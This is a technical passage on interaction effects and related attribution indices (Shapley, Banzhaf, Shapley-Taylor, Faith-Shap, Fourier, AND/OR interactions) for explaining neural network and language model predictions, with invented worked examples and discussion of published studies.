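A negative effect means that the score is lower than the sum of the smaller effects. In the invented example, "impress" adds 1.2 by itself, but when "fails" is present it adds only 0.2, raising the score from −1.0 to −0.8. The interaction effect is the difference, 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0. A negative effect makes sense here because "fails to impress" is a criticism. Phrases that repeat the same information can also have a negative effect, so a negative effect does not always mean that the phrases conflict.

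In an example outside language, Li and Zhang looked at which parts of a motorbike PointNet combines. PointNet is a neural network that recognizes objects from points in space. The light, front wheel and middle of the frame had a positive joint effect on all five motorbikes they show. The handle, front wheel and front of the frame usually had a negative one, even though all three are ordinary parts of a motorbike. The sign gives the direction in which the network's score departs from a sum, and a person who knows what the parts are may not be able to guess it.

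An effect of zero means that the effects of a set's smaller subsets fully account for its score. The phrases in the set may still depend on each other as part of a larger set. Suppose that answering a question takes three documents, and that the model scores 1 with all three and 0 with any fewer. Every pair of documents then has an effect of zero, even though the answer requires both documents in the pair, and the set of all three has an effect of 1.

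An effect is also specific to one input. Ren and colleagues mention a photograph of a cat, in which the pixels of the head might have a large joint effect. The pixels at the same positions in a photograph of a bus would probably have almost none. Similarly, if "never" and "fails" have an effect of +2.0 in one review, they may have a different effect in another.

The size of an effect can exceed anything on the scale of the scores. For BERT, the effect of "never", "fails" and "impress" together is

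0.96 − (−0.89 − 0.96 − 0.95) + (−0.80 − 0.96 + 0.59) − 0 = +2.59,

although none of the eight scores is above 1. The formula adds and subtracts 2^|S| scores, so the largest possible effect doubles with each additional phrase.

Errors grow in the same way. If each score can be off by 0.1, then in the worst case a pair's effect is off by 0.4, and the effect of ten phrases by more than 100. If the errors are independent, the typical error grows only with the square root of the number of scores, so for ten phrases it is 32 times the error of a single score. That is still a good reason to be suspicious of a large high-order effect when the scores are noisy, for example because they are averages over a few random replacements.

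### Everything outside the set is masked

The formula for I(S) uses only subsets of S, so every score it uses is computed with all other phrases under study masked. Adding more phrases to the study therefore doesn't change the existing effects. This is why eight masked versions of the six-word film review were enough to calculate the effects among "never", "fails" and "impress". Shapley values can change when phrases are added. In the question about a film director's birthplace, adding a second copy of one article changed the Shapley values of both original articles, but the interaction effect of the original two would stay at 1.

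The other consequence causes more trouble. A setting in which everything else is masked may be a poor guide to the full sentence. In the invented example, "never" and "impress" have an effect of −0.3, which is what they add to each other when "fails" is masked. If "fails" stays in all four prompts, the same calculation gives

2.1 − 0.4 − (−0.8) + (−1.0) = +1.5.

So "never" and "impress" slightly weaken each other when "fails" is masked (−0.3) and strongly reinforce each other when it is kept (+1.5). The difference, 1.8, is the effect of all three words. Ren and colleagues prove that, for any phrase x outside S, the effect of S together with x equals the effect of S when x is kept minus the effect of S when x is masked. Any of the three words can serve as x. Keeping "impress" raises the effect of "never" and "fails" from 2.0 to 3.8, and keeping "never" raises the effect of "fails" and "impress"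 from −1.0 to +0.8, a change of 1.8 in both cases.

More generally, let C be any set of phrases outside S. If all the phrases in C stay in the prompt throughout, the effect of S becomes

Σ I(S ∪ T), summed over all T ⊆ C.

For a single word, this sum is the change in the score when the word joins the phrases in C. The effect of "never" is −0.6, but adding "never" to "fails" and "impress" raises the score by −0.6 + 2.0 − 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.9. Someone who reads −0.6 as the contribution of "never" to the review would get the direction wrong, because the contribution depends on all four effects.

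The rule about x also provides a quick way to calculate all the effects at once. Take the phrases one at a time. For each phrase, go through the sets that contain it, and subtract the current value of the same set without it. In the invented example, this takes three passes:

| S | Score | After "never" | After "fails" | After "impress" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
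| fails | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| impress | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| never, fails | +0.4 | +1.4 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| never, impress | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| fails, impress | −0.8 | −0.8 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| never, fails, impress | +2.1 | +2.9 | +3.8 | +1.8 |

The last column contains the effects. Among the intermediate numbers, 2.9 is the change from adding "never" to the other two words, and 3.8 is the joint effect of "never" and "fails" when "impress" is kept.

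Kang and colleagues compare this kind of procedure to the fast Fourier transform, a standard shortcut in signal processing, and say it takes about n·2ⁿ steps. For ten phrases, the passes take 5,120 subtractions, while applying the alternating sum to each set separately involves 59,049 terms. Either calculation takes a computer little time compared with running the model 1,024 times to get the scores.

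### Merging phrases

The effects depend on what counts as one phrase. Suppose we treat "never fails" as a single phrase, so its two words are always kept or masked together. Four scores remain: 0 with both phrases masked, 0.4 with only "never fails" kept, 1.2 with only "impress" kept, and 2.1 with both kept. The effect of "never fails" is 0.4, and its interaction with "impress" is 2.1 − 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.5.

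Both numbers are sums of old effects. The 0.4 collects everything that involved only the merged words, −0.6 − 1.0 + 2.0. The 0.5 collects everything that involved "impress" and at least one of them, −0.3 − 1.0 + 1.8. The general rule is similar. Let G be the group of phrases to be merged and T any set of other phrases. Then the new effect of the merged phrase together with T is

Σ I(A ∪ T), summed over all A ⊆ G except the empty set.

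Sets that contain none of the merged phrases keep their old effects.

Another choice is to treat a word as background, keeping it in every masked prompt. If "impress" is background, v(∅) is 1.2 instead of 0, and the effects of the other two words also change.

| Treatment of the three words | Effects |
|---|---|
| Three separate phrases | never −0.6; fails −1.0; impress +1.2; never, fails +2.0; never, impress −0.3; fails, impress −1.0; all three +1.8 |
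| "never fails" as one phrase | never fails +0.4; impress +1.2; both +0.5 |
| "impress" as background | background +1.2; never −0.9; fails −2.0; never, fails +3.8 |

Each row correctly describes the same scores, and the effects in each row sum to 2.1. But the first row has a large third-order effect, the second has only modest effects and none above second order, and the third has a pair effect larger than any number in the first. A statement such as "this model relies on third-order interactions" therefore means little unless the reader knows the units and the background.

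Merging can also hide interactions. The 0.5 in the second row is the net result of three effects, two negative and one positive. Coarser effects can be calculated from the finer ones, but that row alone isn't enough to recover the three effects behind it. A coarser division takes less computation and is often easier to read. The objects that Li and Zhang gave to PointNet had about 2,500 points each, or about 2²⁵⁰⁰ subsets. They grouped the points into eight to ten named parts, such as the seat and the back wheel, which reduced the number of subsets to at most 1,024.

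### Efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry

Game theorists judge a rule for dividing credit by whether it satisfies certain axioms, properties that any reasonable rule ought to have. Ren and colleagues prove that interaction effects satisfy seven axioms, four of which are standard.

*Efficiency* means that all the effects, including I(∅), add up to the score of the full prompt. It is much weaker than universal matching because it covers only the case in which nothing is masked. Shapley values are efficient, but they cannot reproduce the scores of masked prompts.

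*Linearity* means that if one value function is the sum of two others, its effects are the sums of their effects. When v is the sum of the log-odds of an answer's tokens, one can therefore calculate the effects for each token separately and add them up, or trace a large effect on the whole answer to the token responsible. Similarly, if v is an average over many replacements for the masked words, its effects are the averages of the effects for each replacement. Effects on one scale cannot be converted directly into effects on another if the scales are related nonlinearly, as log-odds and probabilities are.

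The *dummy* property concerns a phrase that changes the score by the same amount regardless of which other phrases are kept. The phrase's own effect equals that amount, and every larger set that contains it has an effect of zero. If the amount is zero, the phrase has no effects. This is the desired result for a word that the model ignores, although a real model rarely ignores a word completely, so the word's effects will usually be small instead of zero.

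*Symmetry* means that if swapping one phrase for another never changes the score, the two have equal effects with any set of other phrases. The definition itself does not favor early or rare words.

These four properties exclude some bad definitions, but other ways of scoring groups of phrases can also satisfy all four. Universal matching and the AND rule together uniquely determine the alternating sum.

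The formula assigns a pure AND effect entirely to the set of phrases that produces it. Suppose a model's score is c whenever all the phrases in some set T are kept, and 0 otherwise. The formula then gives I(T) = c and zero for every other set, including the subsets of T and the larger sets that contain it.

### From divisors and dividends to neural networks

The formula is much older than neural networks, and it has two separate histories, one in number theory and one in economics. August Ferdinand Möbius published the first version in 1832, for whole numbers and their divisors. Suppose a function g is a running total, so that g(m) is the sum of f(d) over all the numbers d that divide m. Möbius showed how to recover f from g. The divisors of 30 are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 and 30, and his formula gives

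f(30) = g(30) − g(15) − g(10) − g(6) + g(5) + g(3) + g(2) − g(1).

This is the formula for three phrases. The primes 2, 3 and 5 represent the phrases, and each divisor of 30 represents a selection of them, with 1 as the empty selection.

Rota (1964), in *On the Foundations of Combinatorial Theory*, made this correspondence part of a general theory. The theory covers any collection in which some things come before others, under a mild finiteness condition. The order can be divisibility among numbers, inclusion among sets, or the usual order of the integers. Each order has one rule for undoing a running total. For subsets, the rule multiplies the total for each subset T of S by (−1)^(|S|−|T|) and adds the results. Rota lists this as a corollary under the name "Principle of Inclusion-Exclusion". For the integers, the rule subtracts the previous total from the current one. Rota compares the general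 result to the fundamental theorem of calculus, which relates integrals and derivatives in a similar way.

Rota credited Louis Weisner with the first coherent version of the general inversion formula, said that Philip Hall rediscovered it independently soon afterwards, and credited Morgan Ward with stating it in full generality. He complained that they had not pursued its uses in counting problems.

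Rota's derivation explains the signs without any counting. For one phrase, we subtract the score with it masked from the score with it kept, which gives a factor of +1 for kept and −1 for masked. For several phrases the factors multiply, so a score gets a minus sign when an odd number of the phrases in S are masked. The three passes in the table above apply this subtraction to one word after another.

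In economics, players take the place of phrases, and v(S) is what a group S of players can earn without the others. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) traces the mathematics to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper. Shapley considered simple games in which a group earns 1 if it includes every member of some set T and 0 otherwise. He showed that every game can be written as a weighted sum of these simple games in exactly one way, and the weights are the interaction effects.

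In 1959, the economist John Harsanyi called them dividends. In his interpretation, each group of players declares a dividend, positive or negative, and divides it among its members. The dividends of all the groups within a set of players add up to exactly what the set earns, so the set can pay them all. In *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (Harsanyi, 1963), players negotiate over the dividends inside each group.

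Harsanyi also found that if every group divides its dividend equally, each player ends up with their Shapley value. In the invented example, "never" receives its own −0.6, half of the 2.0 it shares with "fails", half of the −0.3 it shares with "impress", and a third of the 1.8 that belongs to all three:

−0.6 + 1.0 − 0.15 + 0.6 = +0.85.

This explains how "never" could come out as the most positive word in the real review. Its shares of the effects of groups outweigh its negative effect on its own.

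Two phrases can score less together than the sum of their separate scores. "Fails" and "impress" score −1.0 and +1.2 apart, which sum to 0.2, but they score −0.8 together. Economists often assume that two separate groups can earn at least as much together as apart, and Dehez makes this assumption throughout. Under it, the dividend of a pair can't be negative, although the dividend of three players can. The assumption is reasonable for firms and traders, who can always go on working separately, but the words in an input can't be kept separate in this way. Results that rest on the assumption therefore do not carry over to language models, but universal matching and the axioms do, since they hold for any v.

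Ren and colleagues used the dividend in a causal model of a neural network's output. In this model, each set of input variables is a pattern that contributes its effect when all its members are present. They write the effect as w and call it the causal effect of a pattern. Li and Zhang write I(S) and use the term "interaction concepts", while Kang and colleagues write F and use the term "Möbius coefficients". All three groups compute the same number if they use the same value function.

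## Other ways to score a group of phrases

In the invented scores for the film review, the alternating sum for "never" and "fails" is 2.0, their joint effect when "impress" is masked. It does not include their joint effect when "impress" is kept, which is 3.8. Someone who wants to know what the two words do in more typical settings may prefer an average, and game theorists have defined several.

An *interaction index* is any rule that scores sets of phrases. The best-known indices are weighted sums of the effects I(T), so they are easy to compare by hand.

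### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Harsanyi's equal division of each effect gives the Shapley value of a phrase i:

φ(i) = Σ I(T) / |T|, summed over all T that contain i.

"Never" gets 0.85. For the other two words,

fails: −1.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.10

impress: 1.2 − 0.15 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.15,

and the three values add up to 2.1. The *Banzhaf value* is a close relative that gives smaller shares of the larger groups. Kang and colleagues write it as

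β(i) = Σ I(T) / 2^(|T|−1), summed over all T that contain i.

Each word now gets a quarter of the trio's effect instead of a third. The results are 0.70 for "never", −0.05 for "fails" and 1.00 for "impress". They add up to only 1.65, and "fails" has changed sign.

The two values differ because they weight the settings differently. Adding "fails" changes the score by −1.0 when it is the only word, by +1.0 next to "never", by −2.0 next to "impress", and by +1.8 next to both. The Banzhaf value is the average of these four numbers. The Shapley value gives the first and last numbers a weight of 1/3 each and the middle two 1/6 each, because a word comes first in a third of all possible orders and last in another third.

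To score one of ten phrases, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/10 to the case where the other nine are all kept, while the Banzhaf value gives it 1/512. Most of the Banzhaf value's weight falls on prompts with roughly half the phrases masked, and it is hard to know how a model processes those.

### Averaging a pair over settings

Both averages extend to pairs and larger sets. To calculate the *Shapley interaction index* of "never" and "fails", we treat the two words as one unit and put it in a random order with the remaining words. We keep only the words that come before the unit, calculate the pair's joint surplus, and average over all orders. "Impress" comes before the pair half the time, so the index is (2.0 + 3.8)/2 = 2.9. The *Banzhaf interaction index* is the plain average of the joint surplus over all settings of the other words. Here "impress" is the only other word, so there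 are two settings and the index is again 2.9.

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices no longer agree once there is a fourth phrase. If S has s phrases and T is a set of t phrases that contains S, I(T) has weight 1/(t − s + 1) in the Shapley index of S and 1/2^(t−s) in the Banzhaf index. For a pair inside a group of four, these weights are 1/3 and 1/4.

Averaging can change the sign of a result. "Never" and "impress" alone have an effect of −0.3, but both indices give the pair +0.6, the average of −0.3 and +1.5. Both signs are correct because the effect and the indices measure different quantities.

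A common complaint about these two indices is that their scores don't add up to anything useful. The Shapley values already sum to the full 2.1 before any scores for pairs and trios are added. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives an example in which three features contribute 1 each, plus a bonus c when all three are present. The Shapley interaction index assigns c/2 to each of the three pairs, for a total of 1.5c.

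### Indices that add up to the score

The four standard axioms (efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry) determine the Shapley value uniquely for single phrases, but several indices for groups satisfy all four. One is the *Shapley-Taylor index* of Dhamdhere and colleagues. The user first chooses a maximum order ℓ. Sets smaller than ℓ keep their ordinary effects I(S). Sets of exactly ℓ phrases also receive an equal share of every larger effect:

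Σ I(T) / C(t, ℓ), summed over all T ⊇ S,

where C(t, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ phrases out of t. With ℓ = 2, the trio's 1.8 goes in equal parts to its three pairs, and "never" and "fails" score 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.6. There is an equivalent procedure with random orders. This time the two words stay separate, and the setting consists of the words that come before both of them. "Impress" comes first a third of the time, so the index is (2/3)(2.0) + (1/3)(3.8) = 2.6.

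Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from prediction instead. They look for scores for sets of up to ℓ phrases such that adding the scores of all the sets within S comes as close as possible to v(S). Their method measures closeness by weighted squared error, and requires an exact match for the empty prompt and the full one. The solution leaves I(S) in place and adds a multiple of every effect I(T) with T ⊃ S and t > ℓ. The multiple is

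(−1)^(ℓ−s) · s/(ℓ+s) · C(ℓ, s) · C(t−1, ℓ) / C(t+ℓ−1, ℓ+s).

For ℓ = 1 this reduces to 1/t, as in the Shapley value. For ℓ = 2 and three phrases, the method adds half of the trio's effect to each pair's score and subtracts a sixth of it from each single phrase's score.

| | Interaction effect | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley-Taylor, ℓ = 2 | Faith-Shap, ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
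| never | −0.6 | +0.85 | +0.70 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| fails | −1.0 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| impress | +1.2 | +1.15 | +1.00 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| never, fails | +2.0 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +2.6 | +2.9 |
| never, impress | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| fails, impress | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| all three | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.8 | none | none |
| **Sum** | **2.1** | **7.3** | **6.85** | **2.1** | **2.1** |

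The last two columns are also consistent with the Shapley values. For example, the Shapley-Taylor score of "never" plus half of each of its pair scores is −0.6 + 1.3 + 0.15 = 0.85, which is its Shapley value. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) prove in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* that this holds in general. An order-two index of this kind therefore splits a phrase's Shapley value into its own score and its shares of the pair scores, which include any interactions among three or more phrases.

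The usual measure of how well such scores predict the model is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the squared error of always guessing the average score. A perfect explanation has an R² of 1, and a negative R² means that guessing the average would have been better. Across all eight masked versions of the example, the Shapley values alone have an R² of −0.38, Shapley-Taylor scores of order two reach 0.86, and Faith-Shap scores of order two reach 0.93. The example's numbers are invented, but *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier tests on long inputs also found negative R² values for Shapley-based scores.

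### Arguments from small examples

Supporters of each index have examples in which a rival gives scores that seem wrong. Suppose a model answers correctly if it sees any two of three clues. The interaction effect I(S) is 1 for each pair and −2 for the trio. The Shapley interaction index of each pair is then 1 − 2/2 = 0, even though the model needs a pair of clues to answer correctly. Dhamdhere and colleagues raise this objection, and also call the index's score of −2 for the trio unintuitive. I(S) is also −2 for the trio, but it makes sense there because the three pairs contribute 1 each when all the clues are kept, and the −2 brings the total back to 1.

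Tsai and colleagues make a similar argument against Shapley-Taylor. In their example, eleven people work on a task that nobody can do alone. A group of two or more earns one unit per member and loses 0.2 for every pair in it, because some pairs don't get along. All eleven together earn 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. The order-two Shapley-Taylor index gives 0 to every person and every pair, although a group of five earns 3. Faith-Shap gives about 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair, which predicts 2.84 for a group of five.

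This is a weakness if the aim is to predict scores. But a person working alone earns nothing in this example, so zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know what one person earns alone. Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two conflicting attribution methods is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. That seems right here too, and it is a reason to state the index and its maximum order next to any reported interaction.

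### Fourier coefficients

A different expansion uses all the masked prompts for every coefficient. The *Fourier coefficient* of a set T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S), summed over all S ⊆ N,

and the coefficients reproduce the scores through

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over all T ⊆ N.

A score gets a plus sign if S keeps an even number of the phrases in T, and a minus sign otherwise. For "never" and "fails", the four scores where S keeps both words or neither sum to 3.7, and the four where it keeps exactly one sum to −2.1. The coefficient is (3.7 − (−2.1))/8 = 0.725.

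That is 2.9 divided by 4, and the match is no accident. In terms of interaction effects,

F(T) = (−1)^|T| Σ I(R) / 2^|R|, summed over all R ⊇ T,

so a Fourier coefficient is the Banzhaf interaction index divided by 2^|T|, with the sign flipped for sets of odd size. "Never" has a Banzhaf value of 0.70 and a Fourier coefficient of −0.35. Anyone who reads a positive coefficient for a single word as support for the answer has it backwards under this convention.

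Which expansion has fewer nonzero terms depends on the function. A score that is 1 when all of k phrases are present and 0 otherwise has one nonzero interaction effect but 2ᵏ nonzero Fourier coefficients. Parity, which is 1 when an even number of the phrases are present and −1 when an odd number are, has one nonzero Fourier coefficient but 2ᵏ nonzero interaction effects.

### The parity test

Suppose a model receives three bits, all equal to 1, and outputs their parity (XOR), which is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Repeated negations behave a little like this, since each "not" flips the meaning again.

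Suppose first that masking sets a bit to 0. The score is then 1 if one or three bits are kept, and 0 if none or two are kept. The effect of each single bit is 1, the effect of each pair is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and the effect of the trio is 1 − 0 + 3 − 0 = 4. All seven effects are nonzero and their size grows with order, although the rule is simple. The Fourier expansion has only two nonzero terms, 1/2 for the empty set and −1/2 for the trio.

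If we instead replace each masked bit with a random one and average the results, every masked prompt scores 1/2, because its parity is equally likely to be odd or even. The full input scores 1, so the only nonzero terms are the constant 1/2 and the trio's effect of 1/2.

| | Masked bits set to 0 | Masked bits averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each bit | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of each pair | −2 | 0 |
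| Effect of the trio | 4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of each bit | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Shapley interaction index of each pair | 0 | 1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor of each pair, ℓ = 2 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap of each pair, ℓ = 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

For the same model and the same input, a pair of bits can score anything from −2 to 1/4.

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) base a theorem on the averaged version. They show that some pair indices are zero and miss the cooperation among the three bits, while others, such as the Shapley interaction index, are 1/4 or −1/4 and make the cooperation look like a property of pairs. They conclude that a single signed number per pair cannot separate what a feature contributes by itself, what it shares with others, and what it contributes only in combination.

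They propose three numbers per feature instead. They add the feature in every possible setting and record the smallest gain, the gain when the feature is alone, and the largest gain. The smallest gain is the feature's *uniqueness*, the gain alone minus the smallest is its *redundancy*, and the largest minus the gain alone is its *synergy*. Each parity bit has uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy 1/2. Their method measures gains as reductions in the model's error, but the same calculation works on scores. "Never" changes the score by −0.6 when alone and by 1.4, −0.9 or 2.9 in the other settings, so its uniqueness is −0.9, its redundancy 0.3 and its synergy 3.5.

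The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. The zeros for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap hold only with a maximum order of three or more. With a maximum order of two, the formulas give 1/6 and 1/4, as in the table. With a maximum order of three, the trio's own score of 1/2 records the cooperation exactly, so the problem comes from looking only at pairs. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a universal impossibility. Their practical advice still has some merit, because an average such as the +0.6 for "never" and "impress" doesn't show a change of sign that the extremes would.

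### Noise

Averaging over a few random replacements leaves an error in each score, and these errors add up in high-order effects. If the errors are independent with variance σ², the error in an effect of order k has variance 2ᵏσ².

A Fourier coefficient averages all 2ⁿ scores, and its variance is only σ²/2ⁿ. That comparison is a bit unfair, since the coefficient is also a much smaller number. The Banzhaf interaction index is the same quantity on the scale of the effects, and its variance is 2^(2k−n)σ². Here are the typical errors with ten phrases and an error of 0.1 in each score:

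| Phrases in the set | Interaction effect | Banzhaf interaction index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Averaging over settings helps a lot for small sets but not for the full set, which has no other settings to average over. The middle row is the most worrying because ten phrases contain 252 sets of five, and if the errors follow a bell curve, noise alone will give about two of those sets an effect beyond ±1.5.

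Some researchers prefer the Fourier basis for a related reason. Butler and colleagues point out that its terms are orthonormal, so an approximation that predicts the masked scores well must also have accurate coefficients. Interaction effects come with no such guarantee. With ten phrases, an error of just 0.01 in every score, alternating in sign with the number of phrases kept, shifts the tenth-order effect by 10.24. Methods for long prompts often estimate Fourier coefficients first and convert them afterwards, but the conversion,

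I(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ F(R), summed over all R ⊇ T,

multiplies the errors by 2^|T| again. The Fourier basis makes the estimation more stable, but it can't make a high-order interaction effect easy to measure.

To reduce noise, Aghilar and colleagues use the same random replacements for all four scores in a joint surplus, so that much of the error cancels. This helps when scores that differ by one phrase have similar errors, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

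### Pair scores in language models

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested their index on a hundred film-review sentences, using a small sentiment network that predates today's language models. They masked words with zeros and looked for pairs with large scores. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction from the negation was 0.778 of the total change in the network's score. A less obvious pair was "A" and "crisp" at the start of a review, at 0.48. "A" had almost no effect by itself, and they suggest it mattered because it marked "crisp" as an opening word.

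Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested on a larger scale whether such scores follow the structure of language. In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, they applied the order-two Shapley-Taylor index to GPT-2 and BERT on English Wikipedia text, cut to 20 tokens. They sampled random orders of the tokens to estimate each pair's joint effect on every number in the model's output. These effects form a vector, and the score is its length divided by the length of the output vector for the unmasked text. Because the score is never negative, it measures how strongly two tokens interact but not whether they reinforce or weaken each other.

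Tokens interacted more when they were close to each other, and when they were close to the word the model was predicting. To separate the effect of grammar from that of closeness, Singhvi and colleagues compared only pairs that matched on both distances. They counted the grammatical links between the two tokens in each pair, where an adjective is one link away from its noun. For GPT-2, tokens with fewer links between them interacted more in all 15 reported combinations of distances, with rank correlations between −0.05 and −0.09. For BERT, the ten significant correlations ranged from −0.09 to +0.04.

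The paper calls the GPT-2 correlation strong, but a correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. The consistent sign is better evidence, but even that seems doubtful given the 2024 preprint of the same work. In the preprint, Singhvi and colleagues used 50 tokens instead of 20 and reported a strong link with syntax for BERT but not for GPT-2, the opposite of the later result. The link with syntax therefore needs replication on more models and input lengths before anyone relies on it.

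The findings on idioms held up better. A tagging program marked expressions whose words lose their usual meanings, such as "close call", and expressions whose words keep their meanings but often occur together, such as "near miss". In both GPT-2 and BERT, tokens from the same expression interacted more than other pairs of tokens the same distance apart, and the scores were higher for the first kind of expression than for the second. Frequent co-occurrence alone would not explain that difference. The preprint had found the same tendency, though for GPT-2 only at larger distances.

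Both models are small and old by current standards, and the study covers only pairs. For an idiom such as "kick the bucket", the order-two index gives each pair a third of any effect that belongs to all three words, so a reader can't tell from a high score for "kick" and "bucket" whether the effect also depends on "the".

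## AND interactions, OR interactions and the short list that remains

Texts often contain redundant phrases. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, give the example "This movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective alone makes the review negative. Suppose a model's score is 0 when phrases a and b are both masked, and 1 when either or both are kept. The alternating sum then gives I(a) = 1, I(b) = 1 and I(ab) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. These three numbers are correct, but "either one is enough" is a simpler description. With ten interchangeable phrases, the alternating sum gives 1,023 effects, one for every nonempty set of phrases, each equal to +1 or −1.

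The effects in the earlier sections are *AND interactions*, which count only when every phrase in the set stays in the prompt. An *OR interaction* counts in full when at least one phrase in its set stays. A single OR interaction of 1 describes the two phrases above, and a single one also describes all ten. But describing one AND interaction among ten phrases takes 1,023 OR interactions.

### Exchanging masked and kept

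The OR effect of a set S is

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T), summed over all T ⊆ S,

where N∖T means all the phrases except those in T. For the two interchangeable phrases,

I_or(ab) = −[v(∅) − v(a) − v(b) + v(ab)] = −[0 − 1 − 1 + 1] = 1,

and I_or(a) = v(ab) − v(b) = 0, as it should be.

This is the formula for an AND effect with masked and kept exchanged and a minus sign in front. An OR effect is present as long as any of its phrases is kept, so it disappears only when all of them are masked. The formula therefore measures what masking all of S does to the score, beyond what masking its smaller subsets does. The minus sign turns this loss back into a contribution.

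The exchange also means that the formula for an OR effect keeps everything outside S, which the formula for an AND effect masks. For a single phrase, the OR effect is v(N) − v(N∖a), the drop in the score when only that phrase is masked from the full prompt. In the invented scores for the film review, "never" has an AND effect of −0.6 and an OR effect of 2.1 − (−0.8) = +2.9.

OR effects obey universal matching too. When only the phrases in a set S are left unmasked, the prompt's score equals v(∅) plus the OR effects of all sets that share at least one phrase with S. For the film review, the OR effects are +2.9 for "never", +1.8 for "fails", +1.7 for "impress", −3.8, −1.5 and −0.8 for the three pairs, and +1.8 for the trio. They add up to 2.1, as the AND effects do. Ignoring signs, the AND effects total 7.9 and the OR effects 14.3, so the AND description is more compact for this review, though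 the OR description would be more compact for "boring and disappointing".

### Splitting the score

A real prompt probably contains both kinds of relationship, so researchers usually extract both at once. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, print the procedure as pseudocode. With ten phrases it works like this:

1. Run the model on all 1,024 masked prompts.
2. Split each score into two parts, v_and(S) = 0.5v(S) + γ(S) and v_or(S) = 0.5v(S) − γ(S). Each masked prompt has its own adjustable number γ(S), and the parts add up to v(S) whatever γ(S) is.
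3. Compute AND effects from v_and and OR effects from v_or, which gives 2,048 effects.
4. Add up their absolute values, adjust the γ values to make this total smaller, and repeat until it stops falling.
5. Keep the effects whose absolute value exceeds a threshold, and drop the rest. The remaining ones are the *salient interactions*.

For the two interchangeable phrases, setting every γ(S) to half of v(S) puts the whole score into the AND part, and the absolute effects total 3. Setting γ to zero splits the score equally between the AND and OR parts, for a total of 2. Setting γ(S) to minus half of v(S) puts the whole score into the OR part and reduces the total to 1, the smallest possible value, so the procedure finds the simple description in this case. Lou and colleagues report that the adjustment takes 30 to 60 seconds per prompt on an ordinary processor, once the model has produced the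 scores.

The threshold in the last step is a convention. Chen and colleagues set it at 5% of the largest absolute effect for the model. Qin and colleagues rescale the absolute effects to run from 0 to 1 and keep those above 0.1. Their ranking of 50 models by their measure of prompt sensitivity hardly changed across 16 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.20, although the length of the list does depend on the threshold. In the film review, all seven AND effects exceed 5% of the largest one, so a 5% threshold would remove none of them.

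Most implementations also let each score deviate slightly from its measured value, on the grounds that small fluctuations are noise, and choose the deviations that shrink the total further. Lou and colleagues allow up to 1% of the difference between the full prompt's score and the fully masked prompt's score, and Chen and colleagues allow 2%. These deviations can add up, because an effect of order k combines 2ᵏ scores. An allowance of 4%, which one study in the next part uses, can change a fifth-order effect by up to 128% of the same difference. The allowance may well remove real noise, but it also gives the procedure a lot of room to shrink high-order effects to zero.

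### More than one answer

With AND effects alone, universal matching allows only one solution, because 1,024 scores determine 1,024 effects. With both AND and OR effects, there are 2,048 effects for the same 1,024 scores, so infinitely many combinations reproduce the scores exactly. Chen and colleagues show this with a function of five on-off inputs that is the sum of three AND terms and one OR term. This description has four effects, but replacing the OR term x₄ ∨ x₅ with x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅ gives a second correct description with six AND effects and no OR effect.

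They choose between descriptions by Occam's razor and prefer the sparsest one. This is a sensible rule, but it does not always leave a single winner. Consider "never" and "fails" in the invented example, with "impress" masked throughout. The scores are −0.6 for "never", −1.0 for "fails" and +0.4 for both. Here are three descriptions of them:

| | AND effects only | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|---|
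| never | −0.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| fails | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| either word (OR) | none | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| both words (AND) | +2.0 | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| **Total of absolute values** | **3.6** | **2.4** | **2.4** |

All three reproduce every score. The two splits have the same total, which is the smallest possible, and any mixture of them also reproduces the scores with that total. The first split gives "never" no effect of its own and "fails" a negative one, while the second gives "never" a positive effect and "fails" none, and the model's behavior provides no reason to prefer either.

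For a single phrase, an AND effect and an OR effect are equivalent, because both count when the phrase is present. The procedure can therefore divide the phrase's effect between them in any proportion.

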